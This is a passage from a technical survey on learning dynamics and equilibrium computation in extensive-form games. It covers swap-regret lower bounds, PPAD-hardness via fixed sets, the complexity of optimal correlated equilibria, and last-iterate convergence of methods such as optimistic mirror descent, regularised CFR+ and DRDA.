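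That adversary chooses the payoff of every action freely, though, which is impossible in a tree. Payoffs are linear in the sequence form, so a tree with m endings has only m numbers to set, and these determine the payoffs of exponentially many plans. A learner might have been able to exploit this restriction. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that it does not help enough. In some trees, average swap regret of ε takes at least

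exp(Ω(min{m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}))

rounds, where Ω hides a constant factor. Their adversary imitates the normal-form one as follows.

1. The learner picks one of k groups. The environment then picks one of n positions, and the learner answers +1 or −1. A plan therefore consists of a group and a string of n signs.
2. Before play begins, the adversary draws a long list of random strings for each group. These are its targets.
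3. In each round, one target is the winning one. A learner in the right group earns the average, over all positions, of their own sign times the target's sign. A learner in another group earns 0.
4. Within each group, the adversary goes through the targets in order. It may repeat the current one but never returns to an earlier one.

A perfect match earns 1. Two random strings of 1,000 signs agree in 45% to 55% of positions more than 99% of the time, so playing one target when another is the winner almost always earns between −0.1 and 0.1. The strings thus behave almost like separate actions, even though the payoff is linear, being a sum over positions.

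Strings that lie between targets give the learner no advantage. A string can resemble a future target only by luck, and resembling past targets earns almost nothing once the adversary has moved on. Any learner in the tree therefore corresponds to a learner in the normal-form game with nearly the same swap regret, which is large. The exponent 1/14 comes from the length of the strings. To distinguish N targets accurately enough, the adversary needs about log N groups and strings of length about (log N)¹³, so the tree has about (log N)¹⁴ endings.

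The bound does not depend on any unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP. It applies even to learners with unlimited computing power, because they lack information about the next random string. The adversary draws the whole sequence in advance, so it doesn't react to the learner.

The theorem has little bearing on trees of ordinary size. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would reach e²⁰, or about 500 million rounds, only for a tree with 1.6 × 10¹⁸ endings and an error below 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem also concerns an adversary who behaves unlike any sensible player. Daskalakis and colleagues note that some uncoupled rule could still quickly lead players to an NFCE when all of them use it. They also leave open whether the lower bound holds in single-stage Bayesian games, where each player learns a type and then moves once.

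### Computing an NFCE by any method

If everyone's payoffs are known, a computer can find a correlated equilibrium of a normal-form game without learning, by solving a linear program. In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden extended this to many-player games whose full payoff table would be too large to write down, as long as each player's list of strategies is short. Game trees do not meet that condition. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, and von Stengel and Forges, asked whether correlated equilibria can also be found efficiently in trees, and the question is still open.

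The lower bound on rounds does not settle whether a computer can find the equilibrium efficiently. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, Hartline and two co-authors described a type of correlated equilibrium in 2026 that a computer can find efficiently but that a broad class of learning rules cannot reach. Daskalakis and colleagues still regard their bound as evidence against an efficient method, because most types of equilibrium that computers can find efficiently also have efficient learning rules. But in 2026 Anagnostides and the same colleagues found an efficient method for Markov games, in which a fixed number of players move through a sequence of states for a limited time, so acting in sequence is not enough to make the problem hard.

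Most proofs that an equilibrium is hard to compute build a game whose equilibria reveal a fixed point of some map, because finding fixed points is PPAD-hard. These proofs do not work for correlated equilibria, because any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, published in October, and included it in the November version of *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*.

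A fixed set can replace the fixed point. It is a finite set of points in which each point is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. For example, a map that rotates a disc by a third of a turn has only one fixed point, the centre. But the corners of any equilateral triangle around the centre form a fixed set, because the rotation takes each corner to the next. A fixed set can therefore be far from any fixed point, which suggests that it might be easier to find.

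The proof removes this possibility by slowing the map down. Let

f_α(x) = (1 − α) · x + α · f(x),

which moves each point only a fraction α of the way to its image. The slower map has the same fixed points as f, but the triangle is no longer a fixed set. Each corner now moves a short way along a side, so the three images form a smaller triangle inside the first, and repeating the map draws the points into the centre.

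The same happens to short cycles under any map that doesn't change abruptly. Suppose k points form a cycle under f_α, in a region where no two points are more than 1 apart. No step is longer than α, so all the points lie within kα of one another, and the displacements f(x) − x are nearly equal at all of them. These displacements also add up to zero, because the cycle returns to its starting point. Each displacement is therefore close to zero, and every point in the cycle is nearly a fixed point of f.

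Slowing the map by a single factor is not enough for a general fixed set, which can average several images at each point. The proof instead runs the map at several speeds side by side and uses the fact that the same averaging weights must work at all of them. If the fixed set has at most K points, a number of speeds proportional to log K ensures a near fixed point at one of them. In their disclosure, the researchers credit the AI model Astra GPT-6.0 with the idea of using several speeds and say they then simplified the proof.

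Finding a fixed set is hard only when fewer than about 1/ε points are allowed. With more, one could start anywhere, apply f about 1/ε times and take all the points visited, which form a fixed set up to an error of ε.

An imitation game connects fixed sets to correlated equilibria. Ann chooses a point x and Bob a point y. Ann loses the squared distance between x and y, and Bob loses the squared distance between y and f(x). In a Nash equilibrium where neither randomises, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point. In a correlated equilibrium, each x recommended to Ann must be the average of the points that Bob may have been recommended, because that average minimises her expected loss. Likewise, each y recommended to Bob must be the average of f(x) over the points that Ann may have been recommended. Every point recommended to Ann is then an average of the images under f of points recommended to her,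 so these points form a fixed set. Computing a correlated equilibrium of the imitation game with a limited number of recommendations is therefore PPAD-hard.

Payoffs in the imitation game are curved, while payoffs in a tree are linear in each player's own strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues extended the hardness result to polytope games, in which linear inequalities define each player's strategies and payoffs are linear in them. They replaced each square x² with a piecewise linear function. Ten extra variables and a few inequalities can describe 1,024 pieces, which bring the error below one part in a million. A fixed number of additional players then reproduce f by copying Ann's choice.

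Sequence-form strategies also form a polytope, but the inequalities for the extra variables do not fit the constraints of the sequence form. The proof therefore does not produce a game tree, and Anagnostides and colleagues list extensive-form games as open in their table of results.

For polytope games, the theorem holds without further assumptions only when the error is exponentially small. At the more usual error of one over a polynomial in the size of the game, it relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks of simple arithmetic gates whose outputs can feed back into earlier gates. Finding wire values that make every gate approximately correct is PPAD-hard, and the conjecture is that the problem remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail.

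OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in September 2026, in a preprint titled *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, which *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites. The proof covers the original form of the conjecture, which limits how much a problem may grow in translation and is stronger than the theorem on polytope games requires. Given this proof, the theorem holds at both levels of error. Researchers still treat the conjecture as an assumption. Anagnostides and colleagues are waiting for human experts to check the proof, and *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which studies a market for assigning goods, also keeps the conjecture as a hypothesis.

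### Finding the best equilibrium

A mediator would want to find a good equilibrium. The usual problem is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with a total payoff above a given number. In normal-form games, linear programming solves this problem in polynomial time for correlated equilibria. For Nash equilibria, the problem is NP-complete with two players and ∃R-complete with three or more. ∃R is the class of problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

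Vincent Cheval and three co-authors proved in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* that the order is reversed in game trees. For games with chance moves and any number of players, finding the best equilibrium is ∃R-complete for Nash equilibria and PSPACE-hard for the NFCE. Finding the best NFCE is therefore strictly harder, unless ∃R and PSPACE are the same class.

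The reversal has to do with how much space it takes to write down an equilibrium. Under perfect recall, a Nash equilibrium is a list of behaviour strategies no longer than the tree, so finding a good one means finding a moderate number of real numbers that satisfy certain inequalities. An NFCE, by contrast, is a distribution over combinations of plans. The proof uses games of polynomial size in which every optimal NFCE puts positive probability on exponentially many combinations.

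| Equilibrium | Rounds to reach an error of ε | Finding one | Finding the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | no uncoupled rule works in every game | PPAD-complete | ∃R-complete |
| NFCE | m^(1/ε) | open | PSPACE-hard |
| EFCE | m²/ε² | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Normal-form CCE | m/ε² | polynomial time | NP-complete |

The rounds column gives the best guarantees that Daskalakis and colleagues list for a tree of size m, omitting constants and logarithmic factors (in the NFCE row, the omitted factors are in the exponent). The entry for finding a Nash equilibrium applies to two players, and the last column applies to games with chance moves and any number of players.

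With only two players, the best known lower bound for the NFCE is NP-hardness. Cheval and co-authors also announced PSPACE-hardness for games without chance moves, but withdrew the claim after finding that part of the construction did not work. For the NFCE with many players, the only known method is to write out the normal-form table and solve a linear program, which takes exponential time.

### How the tree grows with the number of players

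A bound that is polynomial in the size of the tree is a weaker guarantee as players are added, because the tree grows exponentially in their number. Kuhn poker extends easily to more players. The deck has one more card than there are players, and after the first bet each of the other players folds or calls once.

| Players | Endings of the tree | Information sets of one player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 6 |
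| 3 | 312 | 16 |
| 6 | 972,720 | 224 |
| 9 | 8.4 billion | 2,560 |

With nine players, one player's strategy still fits in a few thousand numbers, but computing its exact expected payoff by going through the tree requires visiting billions of endings every round. The regret bounds hardly reflect this computation. CAOH's bound, for instance, grows only with √n and the size of a player's own strategy.

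Anagnostides and colleagues keep the number of players constant in their theorems because, in games with a compact description, even the expected payoff of independent strategies may be hard to compute precisely when there are many players. If a moderate error is acceptable, a learner can estimate the payoff by drawing the other players' moves at random many times and averaging the results.

### How many rounds a coarse correlated equilibrium takes

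Players can reach a CCE of a game tree in a polynomial number of rounds. In a normal-form game with d actions, Hedge reaches a fixed accuracy in a number of rounds proportional to log d, which is tiny compared with the size of the table. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* that, under an assumption about how hard PPAD problems are, comparably few rounds are not enough in trees with three or more players.

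Their argument adapts an idea that Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade introduced for Markov games. If players choose their strategies independently in each round, their average joint play after T rounds is an even mixture of T strategy profiles, in each of which the players randomize independently. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of this form is called T-sparse, and a 1-sparse CCE is a Nash equilibrium. If T is polynomial and players reach a CCE in T rounds using polynomial-time calculations, they have found a T-sparse CCE in polynomial time. So a proof that T-sparse CCEs are hard to compute also shows that players limited to such calculations need more than T rounds.

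1. Start from a two-player normal-form game G with d actions per player, and build a three-player tree in which the players repeat G many times.
2. Suppose the players have a T-sparse CCE of this tree. A player who deviates does not know which of the T profiles the others are using, but can infer it from their moves. About log T/ε² repetitions are enough to predict their play with an error of ε.
3. From then on, the deviating player can respond almost optimally to the others' independent strategies. In a CCE this must not pay, which is possible only if the strategies include an approximate Nash equilibrium of G.
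4. Each repetition multiplies the size of the tree by a power of d, so the tree has about d^(log T/ε²) nodes.

A polynomial-time method for T-sparse equilibria would thus find an approximate Nash equilibrium of G in a time of about d^(log T), if ε is constant. Aviad Rubinstein had shown that this takes a time of about d^(log d) under the assumption, so log T must be at least about log d. The logarithm of the size of the tree is about log d · log T, which is then at most about (log T)². With |𝒯| for the number of nodes, this gives

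T ≥ 2^((log₂|𝒯|)^(1/2 − o(1))),

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as the tree grows. Ignoring that term, a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ nodes needs at least about 1,000 rounds, and one with 2⁴⁰⁰ nodes about a million. The bound grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the tree's size, so the short learning times of normal-form games are out of reach. It also grows more slowly than any power of the size itself, and the known learning rules need a polynomial number of rounds, so the true answer lies somewhere in between.

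The bound also holds if the players know the whole game, coordinate beforehand, take turns updating or weight some rounds more than others, as long as each round's calculations take polynomial time. It cannot hold for two-player zero-sum games, because players who know the game could compute a Nash equilibrium and play it from the first round. Whether the bound holds for two-player general-sum games is an open question. In 2024, Peng and Rubinstein published a similar hardness result for games with imperfect information.

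Unlike the lower bound on swap regret, this one depends on an assumption, known as ETH for PPAD. It states that no algorithm can solve a particular PPAD-complete problem in much less than exponential time. The problem is to find the end of an exponentially long line, given only a short program that computes each point's neighbours. The assumption is related to the exponential-time hypothesis for satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true. In October 2026, OpenAI released a preprint titled *The Exponential-Time Hypothesis is False*.

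The two hypotheses are separate but related, because one can write the search for the end of the line as a logical formula of similar length. An algorithm that solved satisfiability with n variables in time 2^(n^c), for some constant c below 1, would therefore refute ETH for PPAD too, though a smaller speedup might not. The lower bound on rounds for CCEs is therefore less secure than it was in 2023.

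The corresponding lower bounds for normal-form games are weaker. Players can run Hedge on a game tree's normal-form table without writing the table out, so the bound for trees also limits Hedge and Optimistic Hedge in normal-form games, whatever their learning rates. With d actions, both need at least 2^((log₂ log₂ d)^(1/2 − o(1))) rounds to reach a fixed accuracy, again assuming ETH for PPAD. This is well below the log d rounds known to be enough.

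Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games*, looked for evidence that covers more algorithms. They studied methods that solve a relaxed version of the problem, taken from a standard hierarchy of increasingly precise relaxations, and then turn the result into candidate equilibria to test. For two players with n actions each, they constructed an exponentially large family of games that all have the same relaxed solution but no sparse correlated equilibrium in common. The relaxed solution therefore doesn't help identify the game being played, and each test can rule out only one game. As a result, these methods cannot efficiently find correlated equilibria that mix fewer than about n independent profiles when the error must be as small as one over a certain polynomial in n. The threshold of about n is close to the best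 possible, because n profiles with unequal weights are always enough. Other kinds of algorithm could still succeed, and the argument does not seem to extend to CCEs, since it needs deviations that depend on the recommended action.

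## Whether play itself settles down, or only its average

In a two-player zero-sum extensive-form game, the average strategies of players who use CFR or Hedge approach a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies they use in each round may not. Researchers have since found several learning rules for these games that make the current strategies converge too. Outside zero-sum games, this convergence is guaranteed only near certain equilibria or under strong assumptions.

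### The cost of an average

A CFR program keeps two running totals for every action, one of regrets and one of strategies. It needs the strategy total only to compute the average strategy it returns at the end. In the simplified Texas hold'em game that Zinkevich and colleagues solved, that meant a second table covering 57 million information sets. In larger games, a neural network replaces the table, and the strategies of many networks usually can't be averaged into one network. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) mentions Deep CFR, which avoids this problem by training a separate network to imitate the average.

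An average also adapts slowly. If the payoffs change after 1,000 rounds, half of the average at round 2,000 still comes from the old game. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, give this as a reason to prefer rules whose current play converges.

Lee and colleagues note that in two-player limit hold'em, the last strategy of CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, was better than the average one. But they also report that CFR's current strategies fail to converge in some games, whether it uses ordinary regret matching or CFR+'s variant of it.

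### Why play circles

In matching pennies, let a and b be the amounts by which Ann's and Bob's probabilities of showing heads exceed 1/2. Ann's expected payoff is 4ab and Bob's is −4ab. If each player follows the gradient of their own payoff, a changes at a rate of 4b and b at a rate of −4a. The point (a, b) then circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) at a constant distance.

Real learners update in discrete steps, and a step along the tangent of a circle ends outside it. With a learning rate of 0.05, a² + b² grows by 4% each round until one player's probability reaches 0 or 1.

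*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) proves that play in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games can also keep returning close to where it started. The result covers a family of continuous-time learning rules that includes Hedge.

### Optimistic methods in the sequence form

An optimistic player corrects for the circling by forecasting. In the same example, suppose each player moves in the direction of twice the current gradient minus the previous one. With the same learning rate, a² + b² shrinks by about 4% a round once play settles into a spiral, so the distance to equilibrium halves roughly every 33 rounds.

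Lee and colleagues extended this to two-player zero-sum trees. Each player keeps a base strategy x̂ in sequence form, and in every round does the following:

1. Play the strategy x that maximises η · (the payoff of x against the opponent's last strategy) − D(x, x̂), where D measures the distance between two strategies.
2. After the round, replace x̂ with the strategy that maximises the same expression for the payoffs just observed.

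D determines how much computation each round takes. With the ordinary squared distance, the player has to solve a projection problem over the whole tree. A dilated distance instead adds up the distances between the action probabilities at each information set, weighted by the probability that the player's own moves lead there. The player can then make one small update per information set, working backwards from the end of the tree.

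Lee and colleagues proved that play converges to a Nash equilibrium for any sufficiently smooth distance of this general type. For the dilated version of Optimistic Hedge, they also proved a linear rate, but only if the equilibrium is unique. Even Kuhn poker has many equilibria. Its first player can bet the Jack with any probability α up to 1/3, as long as they bet the King with probability 3α and adjust how often they call with the Queen to match. For the ordinary squared distance, an earlier theorem already implied a linear rate in game trees.

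A linear rate can be arbitrarily slow. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that the current strategies of Optimistic Hedge can take arbitrarily long to converge, even in zero-sum normal-form games of a fixed size.

### Convergence through regularisation

Another way to stop the circling is to change the game slightly. Suppose we subtract a penalty from Ann's and Bob's payoffs, equal for each player to ½τ times the squared distance between their strategy and a fixed reference strategy. The penalty pulls both players inwards, so gradient play spirals into a single point. That point is the equilibrium of the regularised game, not of matching pennies.

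Let the reference strategies be 90% heads for Ann and 50% for Bob, and let τ be 1. Play settles where Ann shows heads 52.4% of the time and Bob 40.6%. If the players take these strategies as their references and continue, play settles closer to the true equilibrium. Each replacement divides the distance to that equilibrium by √17, or about 4.1. After five replacements, both players are within 0.04 percentage points of 50%.

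*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* introduced this approach for trees, and several later algorithms use it. The alternative is to keep the reference and let τ shrink over time. Other results instead fix τ to suit the number of rounds T and reach an error of order log T/T. Cai and colleagues point out that this error is reached only in the last round, and that players could achieve something similar by running any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and then playing the average once. Convergence at every round is stronger, and the best rate they cite for a shrinking τ is about t^(−1/4) after t rounds. They also found a gap in a 2023 proof that claimed a rate of about 1/T by repeatedly restarting with a smaller τ, so that the rate holds only in some rounds.

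Zhang and Stella object that the penalty's size and the timing of the replacements need tuning, which is hard if the payoffs are unknown or keep changing. They use a rule from evolutionary game theory, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which needs no penalty. Write g(a) for the amount by which action a would currently earn more than the player's mixture, or zero if it would earn less. The probability of a then changes at the rate

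g(a) − π(a) · Σ g(a′),

where π(a) is its current probability and the sum runs over all the player's actions. Unlike Hedge, this rule depends only on current gains and not on running totals. In zero-sum games, the sum of the squared gains falls continuously until no player has anything left to gain. If the payoff signals are noisy, play stops at a distance that depends on the noise. Zhang and Stella extend the rule to trees by applying it at each information set with the same weights as CFR.

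### Regret matching and policy gradients

Most of the fast poker programs use regret matching, but until recently the convergence proofs for regularised trees covered only mirror-descent-type methods, such as those of Lee and colleagues. In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that the current strategies of CFR+, a regret-matching method that resets an action's accumulated regret to zero whenever it turns negative, converge in regularised trees where every action must keep a small minimum probability.

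CFR+ has no learning rate to tune, which is useful when solving a sequence of regularised games. RTCFR+, which uses CFR+ in this way, converged much faster in experiments than earlier algorithms with a last-iterate guarantee. According to Meng and colleagues, it is the first algorithm with such a guarantee to do no worse than versions of CFR that return an average strategy.

Reinforcement learning programs usually adjust the action probabilities at each decision point directly, by following the gradient of the payoff. In a tree, the payoff is not concave in these probabilities, so a gradient method might stall at a bad strategy. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first guarantee for such a method in two-player zero-sum trees. Under this guarantee, at least one of the strategies produced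 during learning comes close to a regularised equilibrium, but the last one may not.

Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved that the last one does too. Their proof uses the sequence form, where the payoff is linear. As a result, the payoff in terms of action probabilities has a property called gradient dominance, which means that if small changes at individual decision points gain almost nothing, no other strategy gains much either.

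The strength of this property must depend on how often play reaches each decision point. Suppose a player continues with probability p, then takes the good action with probability s, and earns 1 only by doing both. The payoff is ps. At p = s = 0, both derivatives are zero, although the player could earn 1. A regulariser that rewards mixing keeps play away from such corners. Kalogiannis and Farina showed that several versions of policy gradient reach an approximate Nash equilibrium when they use regularisation and the players update in turn. The number of updates and sampled games is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is the error.

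### Learning from sampled payoffs

Most of the rates so far assume that players learn what each action would have earned. When each player sees only their own action and its payoff, the average strategies in zero-sum normal-form games can still approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2), but current play cannot approach it that fast. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that, if the players cannot communicate, no learning rule can guarantee that the error of current play shrinks faster than t^(−1/4) with high probability, or faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average strategies and, under the t^(−1/4) limit, at least 100 million for current play.

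Near an equilibrium in which players randomise, each player is almost indifferent between several actions, so payoffs carry little information about which way to adjust. To learn quickly, players have to move away from equilibrium. These deviations do little harm to average play, because they can cancel out, but they make current play worse.

A simple scheme shows where the exponents come from. In each round, the players explore with probability ε by taking one step of an ordinary no-regret rule, and otherwise play the average strategy from the exploratory rounds. After t rounds they have explored about εt times, so the average has an error of about 1/√(εt), while exploration adds about ε to the expected error. Choosing ε = t^(−1/3) makes both terms about t^(−1/3). If large errors count for more, as in expected squared error, ε has to be smaller, and the error shrinks only as fast as t^(−1/4).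 The scheme requires both players to explore in the same rounds, which uncoupled players can't arrange.

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, reached the limit without coordination, up to a logarithmic factor. Their method combines a shrinking penalty τ with a shrinking learning rate η. One can find the right speeds by balancing three effects:

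- The penalty shifts the equilibrium by an amount of order τ.
- Noise in the payoff estimates keeps play about √(η/τ) away from the shifted equilibrium.
- Play has to keep up with an equilibrium that moves as τ shrinks, so η · τ must be at least of order 1/t.

Setting τ = √(η/τ) and η · τ = 1/t gives τ = t^(−1/4) and η = t^(−3/4).

The noise needs special treatment because a player estimates an action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action. If an action with probability 1% brings a loss of 1, the estimate is 100. With a learning rate of 0.01, Hedge would then cut the action's weight by 63%. Fiegel and colleagues instead use the log-barrier, a penalty equal to the sum of −log x over all action probabilities x. Their update raises the inverse of the action's weight by 0.01 × 100 = 1, from 100 to 101, so the weight falls by only about 1%.

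In a tree, the player divides by the sequence-form probability of the action instead, and the penalty covers all the entries of the sequence form. If both players use this method in a zero-sum tree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total that they could gain by deviating is at most

C · K · log((t + T₀)/δ) · (t + T₀)^(−1/4)

in every round t. Here K is the number of actions at all information sets of both players, which is 24 in Kuhn poker, while C and T₀ are constants that depend on the settings of the algorithm. The lower bound carries over to trees, so the rate is nearly the best possible there too.

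The method has practical drawbacks. Fiegel and colleagues did not compute the constants and expect them to be large in theory. The method also updates the whole tree every round, even though the players have seen only one path through it. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether a player could update only along that path.

Sampled feedback need not slow the convergence of current play if players also see each other's actions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives a method for normal-form games under which current play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2), the same as average play.

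### Turning an average into current play

Cai and colleagues found a shortcut that works for any learning rule. Each player runs the rule privately and plays the average of all the strategies it has produced so far. The difficulty is that the rule needs to know how its actions would have done against the opponent's private strategy, and the opponent plays an average too. If ūₜ is the list of payoffs observed in round t, the player recovers the missing list by computing

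uₜ = t · ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁).

In round t, each player plays the average of their first t private strategies. Suppose that Bob's private strategies in matching pennies are 50% heads in the first round and 90% in the second, so he plays 50% and then 70%. Heads earns Ann 0 in the first round and 0.4 in the second. From these she computes 2 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.8, which is what heads would have earned against 90%. The private rules therefore behave as if they were playing each other directly.

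With Optimistic Hedge as the private rule, current play in a zero-sum normal-form game has an error of order (log d)/T after T rounds, where d is the number of actions. The calculation needs only convex strategy sets and linear payoffs, so it also works in two-player game trees with sequence-form strategies. When Optimistic Hedge runs over all plans of Kuhn poker, the theorem bounds the error by 60/T chips, which is 0.01 chips after about 6,000 rounds.

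The method doesn't save memory, because each player still has to store the average. The guarantee also requires both players to use the method, although a player can switch to an ordinary no-regret rule if their regret grows too fast. With sampled payoffs, the players have to repeat the t-th average for about t⁴ rounds to estimate the payoffs accurately enough. Reaching an error of 1/t therefore takes about t⁵ rounds in total, so the error after T rounds is about T^(−1/5), a slower rate than that of Fiegel and colleagues.

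The recovery step requires payoffs to be linear in the joint strategy of all opponents. The proof that average play in zero-sum games leads to a Nash equilibrium relies on the same property, which holds with one opponent and in the network games of Piliouras and colleagues, but not in most games with three or more players. Suppose Ann earns 1 if Bob and Carol both show heads, and 0 otherwise. In the first round, both of their private strategies are "heads", and Ann earns 1. In the second round, both are "tails", so Bob and Carol each play their average, which is heads with probability 1/2, and Ann expects 1/4. She computes her payoff against the second-round private strategies as 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/2, although it is actually 0 and no payoff in this game is negative. The error arises because averaging Bob's and Carol's strategies separately discards the correlation between them.

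### Signalling games

Few game trees in economics are zero-sum. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied simple learning rules in signalling games like the job application, in which a sender who knows their type chooses a signal and a receiver responds with an action. An equilibrium is separating if each type sends a different signal, pooling if all types send the same one, and semi-separating if signals reveal the type only partly. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by changing any single choice.

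Proofs that current play converges from any starting point usually assume either monotonicity or the weaker Minty condition. A game is monotone if following the payoff gradients never pushes two strategy profiles further apart. An equilibrium satisfies the Minty condition if, from every strategy profile, the players' gains from moving towards it add up to at least zero, with each player's gain calculated against the others' current strategies.

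Sahitaj and colleagues show that both conditions can fail in a very simple game with two equally likely types, two signals and two actions. The receiver earns 1 if the action matches the type. The sender earns 3/2 for sending the signal that matches their type, plus 1 if the receiver's action matches it. The sender always does better with the matching signal, so the game has a single, strict equilibrium, in which the signal and the action both match the type.

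In the mirror image, each type sends the wrong signal and the receiver interprets it correctly. Each type earns 1 and would earn 3/2 by switching to the matching signal, its equilibrium choice, because the receiver would then choose the wrong action. The receiver earns 1 after each signal and would earn 0 by switching to the equilibrium action. The four changes add up to 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the Minty condition fails, and so does monotonicity.

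The sequence form makes payoffs linear in each player's own strategy, which seems to rule out unusual behaviour here, but the receiver's gradient can be calculated in two ways. The ordinary gradient multiplies the payoffs after a signal by the probability of that signal, so it is linear in the sender's strategy and vanishes if nobody sends the signal. Sahitaj and colleagues divide by this probability, which gives the expected payoff under the receiver's belief about the type. Because that belief comes from Bayes' rule, the result is non-linear in the sender's strategy and undefined for signals that nobody sends. Suppose two types are equally likely, and type 1 sends a signal with probability ε while type 2 sends it with probability 3ε. The receiver's belief in type 2 is then 75%, however small ε is. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is 25%. The belief-based gradient therefore approaches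 no single value as the signal disappears. The ordinary gradient goes to zero, so a receiver who follows it barely learns how to respond to the signal.

The Minty condition fails in the example even without Bayes' rule. In the mirror image, both types and both signals have probability 1/2, so the ordinary gradient is half the belief-based one, and the sum is −1/2 instead of −1. The failure also depends on the payoff units. Multiplying the sender's payoffs by four restores the condition for both gradients without changing anyone's incentives.

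The main theorem of Sahitaj and colleagues is that a separating equilibrium in which every signal is used is variationally stable exactly when it is strict. An equilibrium is variationally stable if, from every nearby profile, the gains from moving towards it add up to more than zero. Two standard families of learning rules, mirror descent and dual averaging, therefore converge to any strict separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it. The same equivalence between strictness and variational stability was proved for Nash equilibria in normal-form games in 2019.

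At a strict equilibrium, a player loses at least some amount δ by making a wrong choice. Gains and losses change by at most L times the distance from the equilibrium, so the equilibrium attracts play within a distance of δ/(2L). In the example, δ is 1 and L is 4, so this distance is 1/8. Play is close enough if the probabilities of a wrong choice by each sender type and by the receiver after each signal add up to less than 1/16. If a player is indifferent between two choices at the equilibrium, the player loses nothing by shifting between them, and nothing pulls play back.

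Known learning rules also lead to equilibrium from every starting point in games like the example, where every type prefers the matching signal whatever the receiver does. The separating equilibrium is the only extensive-form CCE of such a game, so average play approaches it when players use rules that learn an extensive-form CCE. Since the equilibrium involves no randomising, the average can approach it only if play is close to it in almost all rounds.

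Sahitaj and colleagues then tested four learning rules in games with two types, two signals and two actions. Each rule ran 50 times from random starting points. The table shows the share of runs that ended close to an equilibrium and, in brackets, the median number of rounds those runs took. Each round of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, involves 512 games and several updates, so its round count is not comparable with the others'.

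| Equilibria in the game | Gradient ascent | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | 100% (4) | 100% (5) | 100% (4) | 100% (11) |
| One pooling, on the low signal | 100% (9.5) | 100% (13) | 100% (12) | 100% (20) |
| Pooling and separating | 100% (4) | 100% (6) | 100% (5) | 100% (15) |
| Several separating | 100% (6) | 100% (7) | 100% (6) | 100% (10) |
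| Several pooling | 82% (10) | 82% (16) | 84% (17.5) | 98% (16) |
| One semi-separating | 0% | 0% | 100% (70) | 0% |

When a game had several equilibria, the starting point determined which one the players reached. The theorem does not cover pooling equilibria, because they leave a signal unused, so no proof supports the good results for games with one pooling equilibrium. In games with several pooling equilibria, starting near one of them lowered the success rates of the first three rules to about 50%.

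The semi-separating game is a version of the entry game in which the incumbent may be a type that always fights. A normal incumbent sometimes fights too, to be mistaken for that type. In equilibrium, each side randomises to keep the other indifferent, as in matching pennies. Play converged only under the optimistic rule. With four types instead of two, again only this rule converged, but its median time to converge from starting points near the equilibrium rose from about 40 rounds to nearly 10,000. From random starting points, 18% of the runs did not converge within 12,000 rounds.

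### Discounting the past in games with more players

Sahitaj and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier work on last-iterate convergence in trees covered only zero-sum games. There is at least one exception, a method for any number of players from Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025), in *Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation*. The method, DRDA for short, applies at every decision point of a tree. Each action has a score y(a), which changes at the rate

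v(a) − y(a),

where v(a) is how much more the action would earn than the current strategy, given how often current play leads to each position in the information set. Old payoffs therefore fade from the score, whereas Hedge never forgets them. The player chooses a with probability proportional to b(a) · exp(y(a)/ε), where b is a reference strategy and ε sets the strength of the regularisation. Once play has settled, the resulting strategies become the new references and the next stage begins, as in the matching pennies example.

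Lu and colleagues proved three things about DRDA, each under its own assumptions.

Within a stage, play converges at a linear rate if ε is greater than a number λ, which measures how strongly the game can push two strategy profiles apart. In a monotone game λ is 0. The condition only has to hold in a region around the resting point, provided play starts in that region and never leaves it.

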